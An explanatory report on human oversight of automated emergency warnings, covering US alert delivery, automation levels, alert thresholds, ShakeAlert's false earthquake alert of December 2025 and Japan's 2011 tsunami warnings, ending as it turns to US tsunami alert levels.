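# Human oversight of automated emergency warnings

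## How a public warning is issued and where a person can intervene

A public warning is an official judgement that a danger is coming, with the area under threat, the timing and advice on what to do. An alert is the message that delivers the warning by phone, siren, radio or television. Software now reads instruments, detects hazards, drafts warnings and, in some systems, sends alerts to millions of phones before anyone has looked at them. Human oversight means that a person on duty, the operator, can still issue, change, stop or correct a warning. The operator may be a weather forecaster, a seismologist or the emergency manager of a rural county. What the operator can change depends on how far the warning has progressed and how soon the hazard will arrive.

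### The steps of a warning

*Essentials of Alerts, Warnings, & Notifications* (2020), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how a warning is issued. People or sensors detect a hazard, then officials validate the information, decide what to do under policies written beforehand, and distribute the message. An overnight flood on a small river illustrates these steps in more detail.

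Upstream gauges and weather radar take readings automatically, day and night. The operator does not normally change these readings, but can disregard a jammed gauge or phone somebody who lives by the bridge. Software then compares the readings, or a forecast based on them, with a level that people chose in advance, and flags the river when it passes that level. An operator can dismiss the flag, or act without one because a caller has reported water on the road.

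An operator needs more than the water level to judge the danger. A model can project when the crest will reach the town and how high it will be, but it may lack information the operator can add, such as that a campsite has filled up for the weekend. But a good deal of human judgement enters earlier, through the policies and local plans that CISA mentions. If the county plan sets the warning threshold at three metres, the operator is mostly applying a decision that a committee has already made.

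Software can then draw the threatened area on a map, and the operator can redraw it. After that, precision depends on the phone networks. *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and mobile carriers, gives the current US rule that carriers must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile. The rule exempts older networks, older handsets and phones with location services switched off, for which carriers need only approximate the area. The FCC now proposes to end outdated exceptions, which often cause alerts to reach phones in the wrong place.

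An alert to US phones is limited to 360 characters, or 90 on older networks. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) draws on decades of research to list five topics that make people more likely to act in good time: what to do, when, where, what the hazard is and could do, and who is sending the message. Software can fill in most of these from a template, but advice on what to do is harder to get right. "Shelter in place" may be useless to people in mobile homes, and "leave by the valley road" is dangerous if the river has already covered the road. The operator can accept, edit or reject the draft.

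The operator's power to intervene changes most when the alert is sent. A mistake caught before then wastes only some staff time, but a sent alert spreads faster than anyone can react. *Public Warning Systems*, a survey by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), says that cell broadcast, which sends one message from phone masts to every phone in range, can reach millions of people within seconds. The operator can then no longer keep the alert off people's phones and can only send another message to follow it.

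While a warning is active, carriers may repeat it, but their practices differ. In letters to the FCC in 2021, AT&T reported repeating alerts every 60 seconds, and Verizon reported repeating them once, after a minute. T-Mobile had rebroadcast a test message six times at five-minute intervals on its newer networks. A driver who enters the valley 15 minutes after the first broadcast might therefore get the alert from one carrier but not from another. The operator can change the area, timing or advice by issuing an update. The alert expires at a set time unless the operator cancels it sooner. Cancelling stops the alert in the delivery system but does not by itself notify people who have already read it.

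### From a county office to a phone

A US county can send official alerts to all compatible phones in an area through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA). WEA takes messages only through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. To use IPAWS, the county must first apply to FEMA to become an alerting authority, a status that thousands of federal, state, tribal, territorial and local bodies hold. It must also buy FEMA-approved software.

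According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), a county issues an emergency alert by submitting its message to the IPAWS server platform. The platform authenticates the sender and checks that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format that lets many networks read one alert. It then distributes the message along the pathways the county chose, which can include mobile carriers, radio and television stations, the National Weather Service's own radio network and internet services. Carriers join Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) voluntarily, and most participating carriers use cell broadcast. People don't have to sign up to receive these alerts, and they can switch off every kind except the national one.

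The gateway checks that the sender is authorized and the format is right, but not whether the river is rising. A mistaken warning that meets both requirements will pass, so the last person who can judge the content normally works in the office that wrote it.

That office is often tiny. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) found that more than half of local emergency management agencies have one permanent full-time employee or none. Many directors work part-time or hold a second post, and some are volunteers. The finding is approximate because only about 24% of local jurisdictions responded, according to *EM Capacity Study* (2025), a summary page from the International Association of Emergency Managers, which partnered in the research. Offices with nobody free to fill in the survey may well be missing. Larger teams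 can also have other duties. The director in Saluda County, South Carolina, told ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, that his staff of six also handles the county's IT department and a spay and neuter program.

Many of these offices have had little practice. The National Academies reported that state and local governments had originated only 387 WEA messages by August 2016, about four years after the system started. Local use has grown a great deal since. Some agencies have no access to the gateway. A 2020 federal audit, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that local authorities with access covered 70% of the population. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which takes time. A shorter Congressional Research Service paper (2025) reports that several counties still lacked access in 2025 because of cost.

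These numbers limit the kinds of oversight that are possible. If every alert needs approval from two people, an office with one employee at three in the morning has to wake somebody in another building or send nothing.

### Four arrangements of authority

The phrase "a human in the loop" doesn't specify which of these steps the human controls. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes the division of work more exactly, using four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

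For decisions and actions they used a ten-level scale based on Sheridan's earlier work. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

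Four arrangements for emergency alerts correspond roughly to places on this scale.

| Arrangement | What happens | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | Nothing goes out until an operator agrees | 5 or lower | A county emergency manager reads a draft flood warning and presses send |
| Veto window | Software sends the alert after a fixed period unless an operator stops it | 6 | A hypothetical dam alarm sounds the sirens downstream five minutes after a sensor trips, unless the duty engineer intervenes |
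| Supervision after issue | Software sends at once, and operators can only cancel, correct or update | 7 | An earthquake alert reaches phones before a seismologist has seen the data |
| Full automation | Software sends, and nobody has the job of watching or correcting it | 8 to 10 | Equipment at an unattended radio station matches the county code on a weather alert and breaks into the programme |

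The scale fits least well at level 7. It ranks how much a computer does before a person gets involved, but it doesn't account for whether anyone can undo the action afterwards, which matters a good deal once an alert is on a million screens.

Approval before issue and a veto window differ when the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they are asleep or on another call. A system that needs approval then issues no warning, even during a real flood, while a system with a veto window sends its alert whether or not it is correct. On a normal day the two can look almost identical, with the same operator reading the same draft.

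A single warning can also combine several arrangements, because each function has its own level of automation. In the overnight flood, the gauges and the forecast model run with almost no human involvement, an operator must approve the decision to warn, and the radio stations relay the warning automatically. The operator's approval is then only as good as the analysis on the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. An operator who used to read the gauges now has to judge a model's interpretation of them, which takes a different skill.

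### False alerts, missed events and lead time

A false alert warns people of a danger that does not exist or does not threaten them. An accurate flood warning is therefore a false alert for someone two valleys away who is not at risk. A missed event is a real danger for which no alert came in time.

Detection software typically produces a number, such as a forecast river level or a probability, and flags a danger when the number passes a threshold. Suppose 100 storms cross the valley and ten of them flood the town. With the threshold at a forecast level of three metres, the software catches nine of the ten floods and raises 20 false alerts. At four metres, it raises only five false alerts but catches only six floods, because three of the floods it caught before had forecasts between three and four metres. Moving the threshold can therefore reduce one kind of error only at the risk of adding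 to the other, and reducing both requires better evidence.

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm from a missed event and *F* the harm from a false alert, and assume that a timely alert averts the harm. The expected harm is then *p* × *M* from staying silent and (1 − *p*) × *F* from sending an alert, so sending is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed flood does 19 times as much harm as a false alert, the threshold is 5%. An agency that follows this reasoning should expect about 19 in 20 of its most borderline alerts to be false, even though it was right to send them.

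The weak point is the estimate of *F*, because part of that harm comes later, when people who are tired of alerts switch them off and miss the next real one. Concern about this fatigue led the FCC in 2025 to require support for silent alerts, which arrive without the usual sound and vibration. The Congressional Research Service also reports that some officials avoid broadcast alerts because they fear causing panic. In the formula, these officials are assigning a very high value to *F*.

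Waiting for better evidence usually takes up time that the people at risk need. Lead time is the interval between the arrival of an alert and the arrival of the hazard, and recipients rarely spend all of it getting to safety. The National Academies describe a delay after almost every alert, as people check with others whether the danger is real (which researchers call milling), wait for family members and collect what they need. If a flood is 40 minutes away and a household needs 25 minutes for these steps, a ten-minute review by an operator leaves five minutes to get out.

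Those ten minutes may be worthwhile if the operator has evidence that the software lacks, such as the caller at the bridge, because then both kinds of error can fall. An operator who looks at the same numbers as the software but trusts them less has in effect raised the threshold and used up lead time. Operators also make mistakes in judgement and at the keyboard. For hazards ranging from earthquakes, with seconds of warning, to floods, with hours, the case for including a person depends on whether that person prevents more harm than the delay and their own errors cause.

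## Earthquake alerts sent with no human check

Earthquakes leave less time to check a warning than any other natural hazard that sets off public alerts. Nobody can predict them, so software has to detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert people before the shaking reaches them. People usually get a few seconds of warning, though those far from the source sometimes get a minute or more. The software sends these alerts before anyone has looked at the data.

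### Where the seconds go

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. Primary waves, or P-waves, travel at about six kilometres a second in rock and rarely cause strong shaking. Secondary waves, or S-waves, are slower and do more of the damage. Data travels far faster than either, so when a sensor near the fault detects the P-waves, a computer can alert a town 80 kilometres away before the S-waves arrive.

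ShakeAlert, the US system for California, Oregon and Washington, began sending public alerts in October 2019. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and other partners. *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of about 1,400 seismic stations that send readings to four processing centres, where an algorithm called EPIC checks them for P-waves. Once at least four stations have registered P-waves, EPIC estimates where the earthquake began and its magnitude, a measure of its size at the source.

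EPIC's first estimate can be badly wrong because it uses only the first four or five seconds of P-waves at each station, while a large fault may keep breaking for tens of seconds. Two more algorithms therefore follow the earthquake as it grows. FinDer works out the length of the break from the strongest shaking so far, and GFAST-PGD uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved.

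The software then converts magnitude and distance into expected shaking on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, which describes effects at a particular place. Intensity 3 is weak shaking that many people miss, 4 is light, 5 is moderate, and 6 is strong enough to cause damage. If the estimates pass preset thresholds, the software publishes a message, which licensed partners such as Google and the MyShake app turn into alerts and WEA also carries.

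Where seismic stations are close together, the first message is ready four to six seconds after the earthquake starts. McGuire and colleagues estimate that many users receive it half a second to five seconds later, although a 2019 test of Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) measured delays from four seconds to tens of seconds. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (Rowan, 2022) reported that early alerts sent through FEMA's channels often arrived after intense shaking had begun. Recipients also need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, get under a table and hold on. The alert often comes too late for people within about 30 kilometres of the epicentre, the point on the surface above where the earthquake starts.

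In the magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale, California, in 2022, ShakeAlert provided 0 to 12 seconds of warning where the shaking reached intensity 8, and up to 23 seconds where it reached 6, before subtracting any delivery delay. If an operator had taken ten seconds to check the data, or had been given ten seconds to veto the alert, the worst-hit places would have had at most two seconds of warning. For the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum warning of 5 to 55 seconds before potentially damaging shaking. People therefore supervise ShakeAlert after it issues alerts instead of approving each alert first, because waiting for approval would take the warning away from the people in most danger.

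### The false alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert published a false message reporting a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, when none had occurred. According to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025), the software's estimates had S-waves reaching Carson City about seven seconds after the message, Reno after 12 and South Lake Tahoe after 15. An operator approving the alert would have had to spot the error within those few seconds.

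WEA, MyShake and phone operating systems all relayed the alert. A Reuters witness, in a report carried by Aletihad, said phones buzzed in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles from the supposed epicentre. Sacramento is much closer, yet the forecast there was only for weak shaking, below WEA's threshold, so the Bay Area alerts probably came from apps and operating systems with lower thresholds.

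Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist and the lead author of the 2025 paper, said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system is fully automated and that staff are on watch around the clock. When the alert went out, he said, they checked the data, saw that the alert was false and removed the earthquake from the USGS web pages. This took minutes at most, but that was far too slow to stop the alert from reaching phones. One MyShake user wrote that the app woke her up and that the earthquake was no longer listed when she looked again.

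USGS published preliminary findings in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* on 13 January 2026. ShakeAlert's software had interpreted signals from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as a single earthquake. Three produced false readings because of malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth was faulty, and a fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise, which is common in cities but rarely strong enough to matter. USGS acknowledged that the software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

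Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had played a role in the false alert, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, a New York Times article (Graff, 2025). Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps operate ShakeAlert, said the malfunctioning station had caused problems with data transmission and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

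The requirement for four stations guards against coincidence. A lorry often drives past one sensor, but four lorries will hardly ever pass four sensors in the right order within a few seconds. This reasoning only works if the stations fail independently, and three of these five did not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any one fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false reading in a given minute. Five separate faults would then coincide with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. If a single communications failure corrupts three stations at once, only three faults need to coincide, and the probability is 10⁻⁹, a million times higher. Real faults can last for hours, which makes an overlap even more likely.

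If the software had counted the three stations with bad communications as one source, it would have had three sources, below its minimum of four. But this rule might also delay alerts for real earthquakes in Nevada. Stations that share a link would count for less, so the software might have to wait for the waves to reach stations further away.

As an immediate fix, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert while they investigated, according to Graff. In January, USGS said it would change how the software recognizes and processes false triggers, but gave no details or date. The problem was not entirely new, since Lux and colleagues list the handling of spurious triggers among the issues that the Cape Mendocino earthquake had revealed a year before.

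The false alert also caused a political argument. In a letter dated 10 December, five Democratic members of Congress from California asked the director of USGS why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards exist to validate unusual readings, how USGS was working with local emergency managers and what criteria determine when the public gets an alert (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the error drew attention to federal funding cuts and layoffs. The Department of the Interior replied that the cause was purely technical and called it "deeply irresponsible" to politicize it. The January findings describe technical faults but leave open whether better maintenance would have prevented them, so they don't settle the argument.

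### How good the record is

KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes a MyShake statement that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. By that count, fewer than one alert in 170 resulted from sensors wrongly reporting an earthquake.

The count provides less evidence about destructive earthquakes, which are rare. Rowan noted that the first 51 public alerts, sent up to the end of 2021, were all for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage. The count also classes an alert as correct if the earthquake was real, even if the people who received it were in no danger.

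On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits, in Mendocino County, and caused damage and injuries. ShakeAlert's partners notified well over a million people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026), and most people in the Bay Area felt nothing. For someone in Oakland who got under a desk and felt nothing, this was a false alert. Alerts went as far south as Modesto, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). In northern Nevada, more than 180 miles from the epicentre, phones displayed "Earthquake detected nearby", according to KUNR's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026).

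Robert de Groot of USGS told ABC7 that the wide reach resulted from the thresholds. Alerting people at low expected intensity gives those near the epicentre more time, but it also alerts people too far away to feel anything. He thought they would benefit from the practice. That may be true of an occasional alert, but McGuire and colleagues warn that nobody yet understands how alert fatigue works with earthquake warnings.

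Several people described the December alert as the first of its kind, but that claim needs qualification. Lux told the New York Times that the system had never mistakenly sent a warning before. However, in May 2020, people in Ridgecrest, California, received an alert for shaking that never came. *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm* (Nolan, 2023) calls that the first false alert of its kind in the country. Insurance Journal's *California Earthquake False Alarm Offers a Lesson for Crisis Communicators* (2023) attributes it to a test message with the wrong location. The article dates the error to May 2019, but also places it ten months after the Ridgecrest earthquakes of July 2019, so the year must be 2020.

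De Groot was more careful than Lux, telling KQED that the 2025 alert was the first "through and through" false alert caused by something in the field. The two accounts are consistent if the 2020 error came from a test and the 2025 error was the first to come from the sensors. In October 2023, MyShake also sent a scheduled drill seven hours early, at 3:19 a.m., because of a time zone mix-up. The drill woke people up, but it was a test of the app rather than a warning.

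A different kind of error occurred in March 2026, when the automated USGS listings showed nonexistent earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 at several places in Northern California. No phones sounded, but SFist, a San Francisco news site, described the errors as the second false alarm in four months. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the agency automatically posts most US earthquakes online if they meet its quality standards, and seismologists delete the mistakes.

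Those entries were in any case too small to set off a public alert, which requires an estimated magnitude of at least 4.5. The same threshold has kept ShakeAlert's own errors from reaching the public. KNX, a Los Angeles radio station, reported that ShakeAlert had detected a false magnitude 4.0 earthquake near Catalina Island and that no public alert followed. The threshold does not block larger false detections, such as one of magnitude 5.9.

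### When the earthquake is real and the estimate is wrong

ShakeAlert's first magnitude estimates tend to be too high. McGuire and colleagues trace this to a change in EPIC, which now gives more weight to the stations with the longest recordings. This lets the estimate rise faster in a large earthquake, but makes it too high for some moderate ones. When an earthquake struck Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first estimate was magnitude 6.4, which fell to 5.5 five seconds later. For a magnitude 4.8 earthquake at El Centro in February 2024, the first estimate was 5.8.

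To limit unnecessary alerts, the designers added a rule called the Alert Pause. For the first five seconds after the first message, no alert can extend more than 100 kilometres from the epicentre. The software then alerts everyone in the affected area, based on its latest estimate. This lets people near the epicentre get an alert quickly from a rough estimate, while alerts to people further away wait for a better one. At Prattville the pause prevented unnecessary WEA messages to Sacramento, and at El Centro it kept app alerts out of Los Angeles.

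The pause allows time for more evidence before distant recipients are alerted, which is part of what an operator might do. It works when later evidence corrects the first estimate. In December 2025, the first and last magnitude estimates were both 5.9, so the five-second wait made no difference.

Estimates can also be too low, so people who need an alert may not get one. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as sensors. A phone that detects a sudden movement sends its readings and rough location to a server, which looks for the pattern of an earthquake across many phones. By September 2025, the system had issued more than 116 million alerts in Türkiye for 203 detected earthquakes.

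A magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck beneath the Sea of Marmara on 23 April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Google, reconstructed how the Android system responded. The system detected the earthquake in a little over five seconds and estimated its magnitude at 4.8. About 12 seconds later the estimate had climbed to just over 6.0, where it stopped. More than 16 million phones received an alert.

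Google sends a quiet "Be Aware" notification for weak shaking and a loud "Take Action" alarm for moderate shaking or worse. The quiet alert worked well. Of the people living where the shaking was noticeable, 90% could have received it in time if they had an online Android phone, with a median warning of 56 seconds.

The loud alert almost completely failed. About eight million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, and only 117,000 of them, around 1%, could have received "Take Action". Even for them, it would have come 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking reached that strength. The final magnitude estimate was less than 0.2 too low, but that made the area for the loud alert too small, and much of that area was at sea. Most of the eight million had already received the quiet notification. The 90% success rate is therefore accurate only for weak shaking, and it is quite misleading about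 how well the system warned people who needed to take cover.

Recipients' accounts are also less favourable than the 90% figure. Of the 67,056 people who answered a survey attached to the alert, half said it came before the shaking, 27% during it and 23% afterwards. These figures are a rough guide because people chose whether to answer. Within 50 kilometres of the epicentre, most respondents got the alert during or after the shaking. Even so, 92% of respondents called the alert useful.

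An aftershock struck two minutes after the main earthquake. Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.1, too low for an alert, while other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the first alert may have contributed to the low estimate, because millions of people had just picked up their phones, and phones measure shaking poorly when held.

An operator probably could not have helped here. If several seismic agencies disagreed by more than a whole unit of magnitude after the event, a person on shift would not have produced a better magnitude estimate in five seconds. Requiring a different level of shaking for a loud alert could have made a difference, but Google had set that level long before the earthquake.

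### What people decide in advance

USGS and the three states' emergency agencies set minimum thresholds for public alerts, and the organisations that deliver the alerts choose their own thresholds within those limits. The values below come from McGuire and colleagues. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists the same values for MyShake and WEA.

| Alert | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected shaking |
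|---|---|---|
| MyShake | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| WEA | 5.0 | 4 (light) |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | 5 (moderate) |

The shaking threshold affects how early an alert arrives as well as how far it reaches. For a town 50 kilometres from the epicentre of a growing earthquake, the software might at first estimate a low magnitude and predict only light shaking, which is enough to trigger an alert set at intensity 4. An alert set at intensity 5 goes out only once the estimate has risen, and by then the S-waves may be close.

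McGuire and colleagues replayed past earthquakes through the software to measure how the alert threshold affects warning times. In earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7 on land, assuming a five-second delay for data and delivery, alerts set at intensity 5 gave more than ten seconds' warning to only about a quarter of the places with strong shaking. Alerts set at intensity 4 did much better. Lowering the threshold to intensity 3 made little further difference to warning times but typically enlarged the alerted area three to five times.

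This weakens the case for alerting people who expect only weak shaking. De Groot is right that a lower threshold buys time, but on this evidence most of the gain comes from lowering it from 5 to 4. MyShake may be disturbing a great many people for very little benefit. The paper also reports that the minimum magnitude could be raised to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes. That would reduce the number of alerts, but it would not have prevented those sent in June 2026 for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake. These results come from the people who build and run ShakeAlert, so an independent replay would be useful.

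People also choose how to draw the alert area. The software uses the median expected shaking at each distance, so some places will shake harder than expected. *Optimizing earthquake early warning alert distance strategies* (2020), a USGS publication, points out that even if the estimated magnitude and location are exactly right, some people outside the area will feel light shaking and receive no alert.

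The algorithm from which EPIC derives required agreement from at least four stations with 0.2 seconds of data each, and applied regional rules that accounted for station density, according to *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019). Requiring six stations would have blocked the false alert in December, when only five misread. But McGuire told FOX 5 DC that stations stand about 20 kilometres apart, and P-waves take more than three seconds to cover that distance. Each extra station can therefore delay the alert by up to a few seconds in every real earthquake, to avoid an error that the sensors have caused once in six years.

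All these settings reach the public through software releases, which the ShakeAlert team tests on recorded and simulated earthquakes. *Earthquake Early Warning Testing* (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026) gives the principle that a change should improve warning time or accuracy while adding as little complexity as possible. The two main measures the team uses to balance these aims are the share of places with strong shaking that get at least ten seconds' warning and, roughly, the share of WEA alerts that arrive ahead of shaking that people would notice. Software that alerted the whole West Coast every time would score very well on the first measure but very poorly on the second.

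The tests can miss problems that their cases don't cover, as the team learned in July 2019, when earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest during ShakeAlert's public trial in Los Angeles County. In the first earthquake, the system gave no significant warning to places where instruments recorded strong shaking. In the second, 25% to 30% of places with intensity 6 shaking could have had a usable warning, but no place with recorded shaking of intensity 7 or more could have.

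Delayed data and a decision people had made in advance were both partly to blame. That version of the software relied so heavily on EPIC's early readings that its estimate could not have reached magnitude 7.1 even with perfect data. The tests had concentrated on small and moderate earthquakes and had not exposed the flaw. The team spent years reworking the software and added many more large earthquakes, including Japanese ones, to the tests. The reworked software, version 3, went live in March 2024.

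### How far oversight in advance can go

For people near the epicentre, almost all human oversight of the decision to send an earthquake alert takes place before the earthquake. People on duty still have work to do afterwards. USGS staff review ShakeAlert messages for earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more before the agency posts them on its earthquake website. In December the staff on watch established that the alert was false, and stations were taken offline so that they could not trigger another.

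Alerts to distant places also leave more time for a human check. USGS's forecast for Carson City and Reno implies that S-waves travel at about 3.6 kilometres a second, so they would have needed about 80 seconds to reach the Bay Area. In principle, ShakeAlert could alert nearby towns at once and give an operator 30 seconds to stop the alert for everyone further away. That might have kept the alert from reaching San Francisco.

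A 30-second human review would have two drawbacks. The operator would have to recognise a false alert within that time, at any hour, after years in which nearly every alert had been real. The review would also delay warnings to distant places, which the largest earthquakes can still shake severely. In McGuire and colleagues' replay of the magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Tokachi, Japan, in 2003, one site more than 120 kilometres from the epicentre had intensity 9 shaking and could have had over 40 seconds' warning. A 30-second review would have used up most of that time. For moderate earthquakes, a longer automatic pause or a higher threshold for distant phones looks like a simpler way to get much of the benefit.

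Because no one checks an earthquake alert before it goes out, most of the responsibility lies with people who make decisions beforehand. Nothing published about the 4 December alert suggests that anyone on duty made a mistake. The decisions that mattered were how many stations had to agree, whether three stations on one failing link should count as three, and how well to maintain a power supply in Nevada. The members of Congress who wrote afterwards were right to ask about safeguards and criteria, but the best time to ask is before a software release. Tests at that stage could include a broken link, a faulty instrument and a noisy street all at once.

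## Tsunami warnings decided in the first minutes

A tsunami is a series of waves that begins when an earthquake or landslide suddenly shifts a large volume of water. The waves can reach the nearest coast within minutes but take many hours to cross an ocean. Scientists on duty at a tsunami centre therefore have some time to look at the evidence, unlike ShakeAlert's staff. The scientists must judge whether the first estimate of the earthquake is right and, much later, whether the danger has passed.

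### From the earthquake to the first bulletin

As with earthquake alerts, software first locates the earthquake and estimates its magnitude. It then has to predict the waves, but simulating a tsunami at that point would take too long. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), which issues Japan's warnings, has therefore built a database of tsunami simulations for earthquakes of many sizes in many places. *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes how JMA's software finds the closest match in this database and takes from it the expected wave heights and arrival times for each of 66 stretches of coast. JMA aims to issue its first warning about three minutes after the earthquake.

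The US National Tsunami Warning Center in Palmer, Alaska, has five minutes to send its first message about an earthquake. Its warning coordinator, Dave Snider, calls the first messages "largely procedural" in an article by Owen (2025), *Anatomy of a tsunami warning*. A duty scientist would most like to know which way the fault moved. A thrust fault pushes the sea floor up and lifts the water above it, while the two sides of a strike-slip fault slide past each other, usually without causing a dangerous wave. But Snider says that scientists may not know the type of movement for as long as 20 minutes. After five minutes they have little more than a magnitude and a location, and they apply the centre's preset criteria to these. A person can still intervene before the message goes out, but the decision is mostly based on the criteria.

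After the first warning, JMA staff re-examine the earthquake and watch sea-level readings from coastal tide gauges and offshore instruments. They can normally calculate a more reliable magnitude after about 15 minutes, and they update the warning to match.

These updates can change a forecast greatly. *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025* (Nishimae, 2025) describes three successive forecasts that JMA's centre for the north-west Pacific sent to neighbouring countries after an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The first forecast for Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian town in the Kuril Islands, was 0.3 to 1 metre, based on a stored scenario for magnitude 8.0. A scenario for magnitude 8.7 raised it to between 1 and 3 metres. A simulation of the actual earthquake then gave 5 to 10 metres, but that forecast came nearly two hours after the earthquake.

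### Japan's first warning on 11 March 2011

The earthquake off north-eastern Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, but the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) first estimated it at 7.9. JMA issued a warning at 14:49 and a minute later forecast waves of six metres for Miyagi Prefecture and three metres for Iwate and Fukushima. Gauges at several ports recorded more than eight metres before the waves damaged them or cut off their data, and surveyors found traces of water up to 16 metres high around Ofunato, in Iwate. About 20,000 people died or went missing. JMA concluded that the low forecasts may have led some people to trust their sea walls and leave too late.

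The first magnitude was too low because JMA's quick method measures only seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. The largest earthquakes produce hardly more of these waves than a magnitude 8 earthquake does, and their extra energy goes into waves with much longer periods. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 45 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.9 earthquake.

JMA did check whether the first magnitude estimate was plausible. Research had led it to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. The estimate fell within that range, so JMA accepted it, and the expert knowledge behind the check made the error harder to notice.

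JMA could not calculate the more reliable magnitude for its scheduled correction after 15 minutes, because strong shaking had pushed most of Japan's broad-band seismometers, which record the slower waves, beyond their range. At about 15:10 a GPS buoy ten kilometres off the city of Kamaishi recorded a rapid rise in sea level. JMA raised its forecasts at 15:14, to over ten metres for Miyagi and six metres for Iwate and Fukushima. At 15:30 it extended the forecast of over ten metres to the coast from Iwate to Chiba, near Tokyo. JMA used data from around the world to settle on a magnitude of 8.8, but this took until about 50 minutes after the earthquake, when the tsunami's size was already clear from the waves.

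More time for deliberation would probably not have improved the first warning, because the staff accepted the magnitude estimate of 7.9 and had no way to detect that it was too low. Better methods would have helped a great deal. There were pressure gauges on the sea floor further out than the buoy, but JMA had no procedure for using them to update a warning. JMA reports that a different calculation, using instruments that measure acceleration, reaches 8.8 for this earthquake within 140 seconds. That would have been in time for the first bulletin.

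Under a system JMA introduced in March 2013, several automatic methods test whether the first magnitude estimate might be too low. If so, JMA assumes the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area. Its bulletin then describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving heights in metres, and may compare it to the 2011 disaster. About 15 minutes later, JMA replaces these words with heights based on better data.

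The new rule accepts more false alerts in exchange for fewer missed events. JMA's reason is that a power cut may stop a second warning from reaching people, so the first must not be too low. JMA also stopped publishing small early readings. In 2011 it had announced a first wave of 0.2 metres at one site, which may have persuaded people that the tsunami was minor. If measured waves are still far below the forecast during a warning, the bulletin now reads only "Currently Observing".

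### The California warning of 5 December 2024

The United States has several levels of tsunami alert. A "warning", the highest level, is for waves above three feet or of unknown height and tells people to move inland or to high ground. An "advisory" is for waves of one to three feet and tells people to stay out of the water and away from the shore. A "watch" means a tsunami is possible and people should be ready to act.

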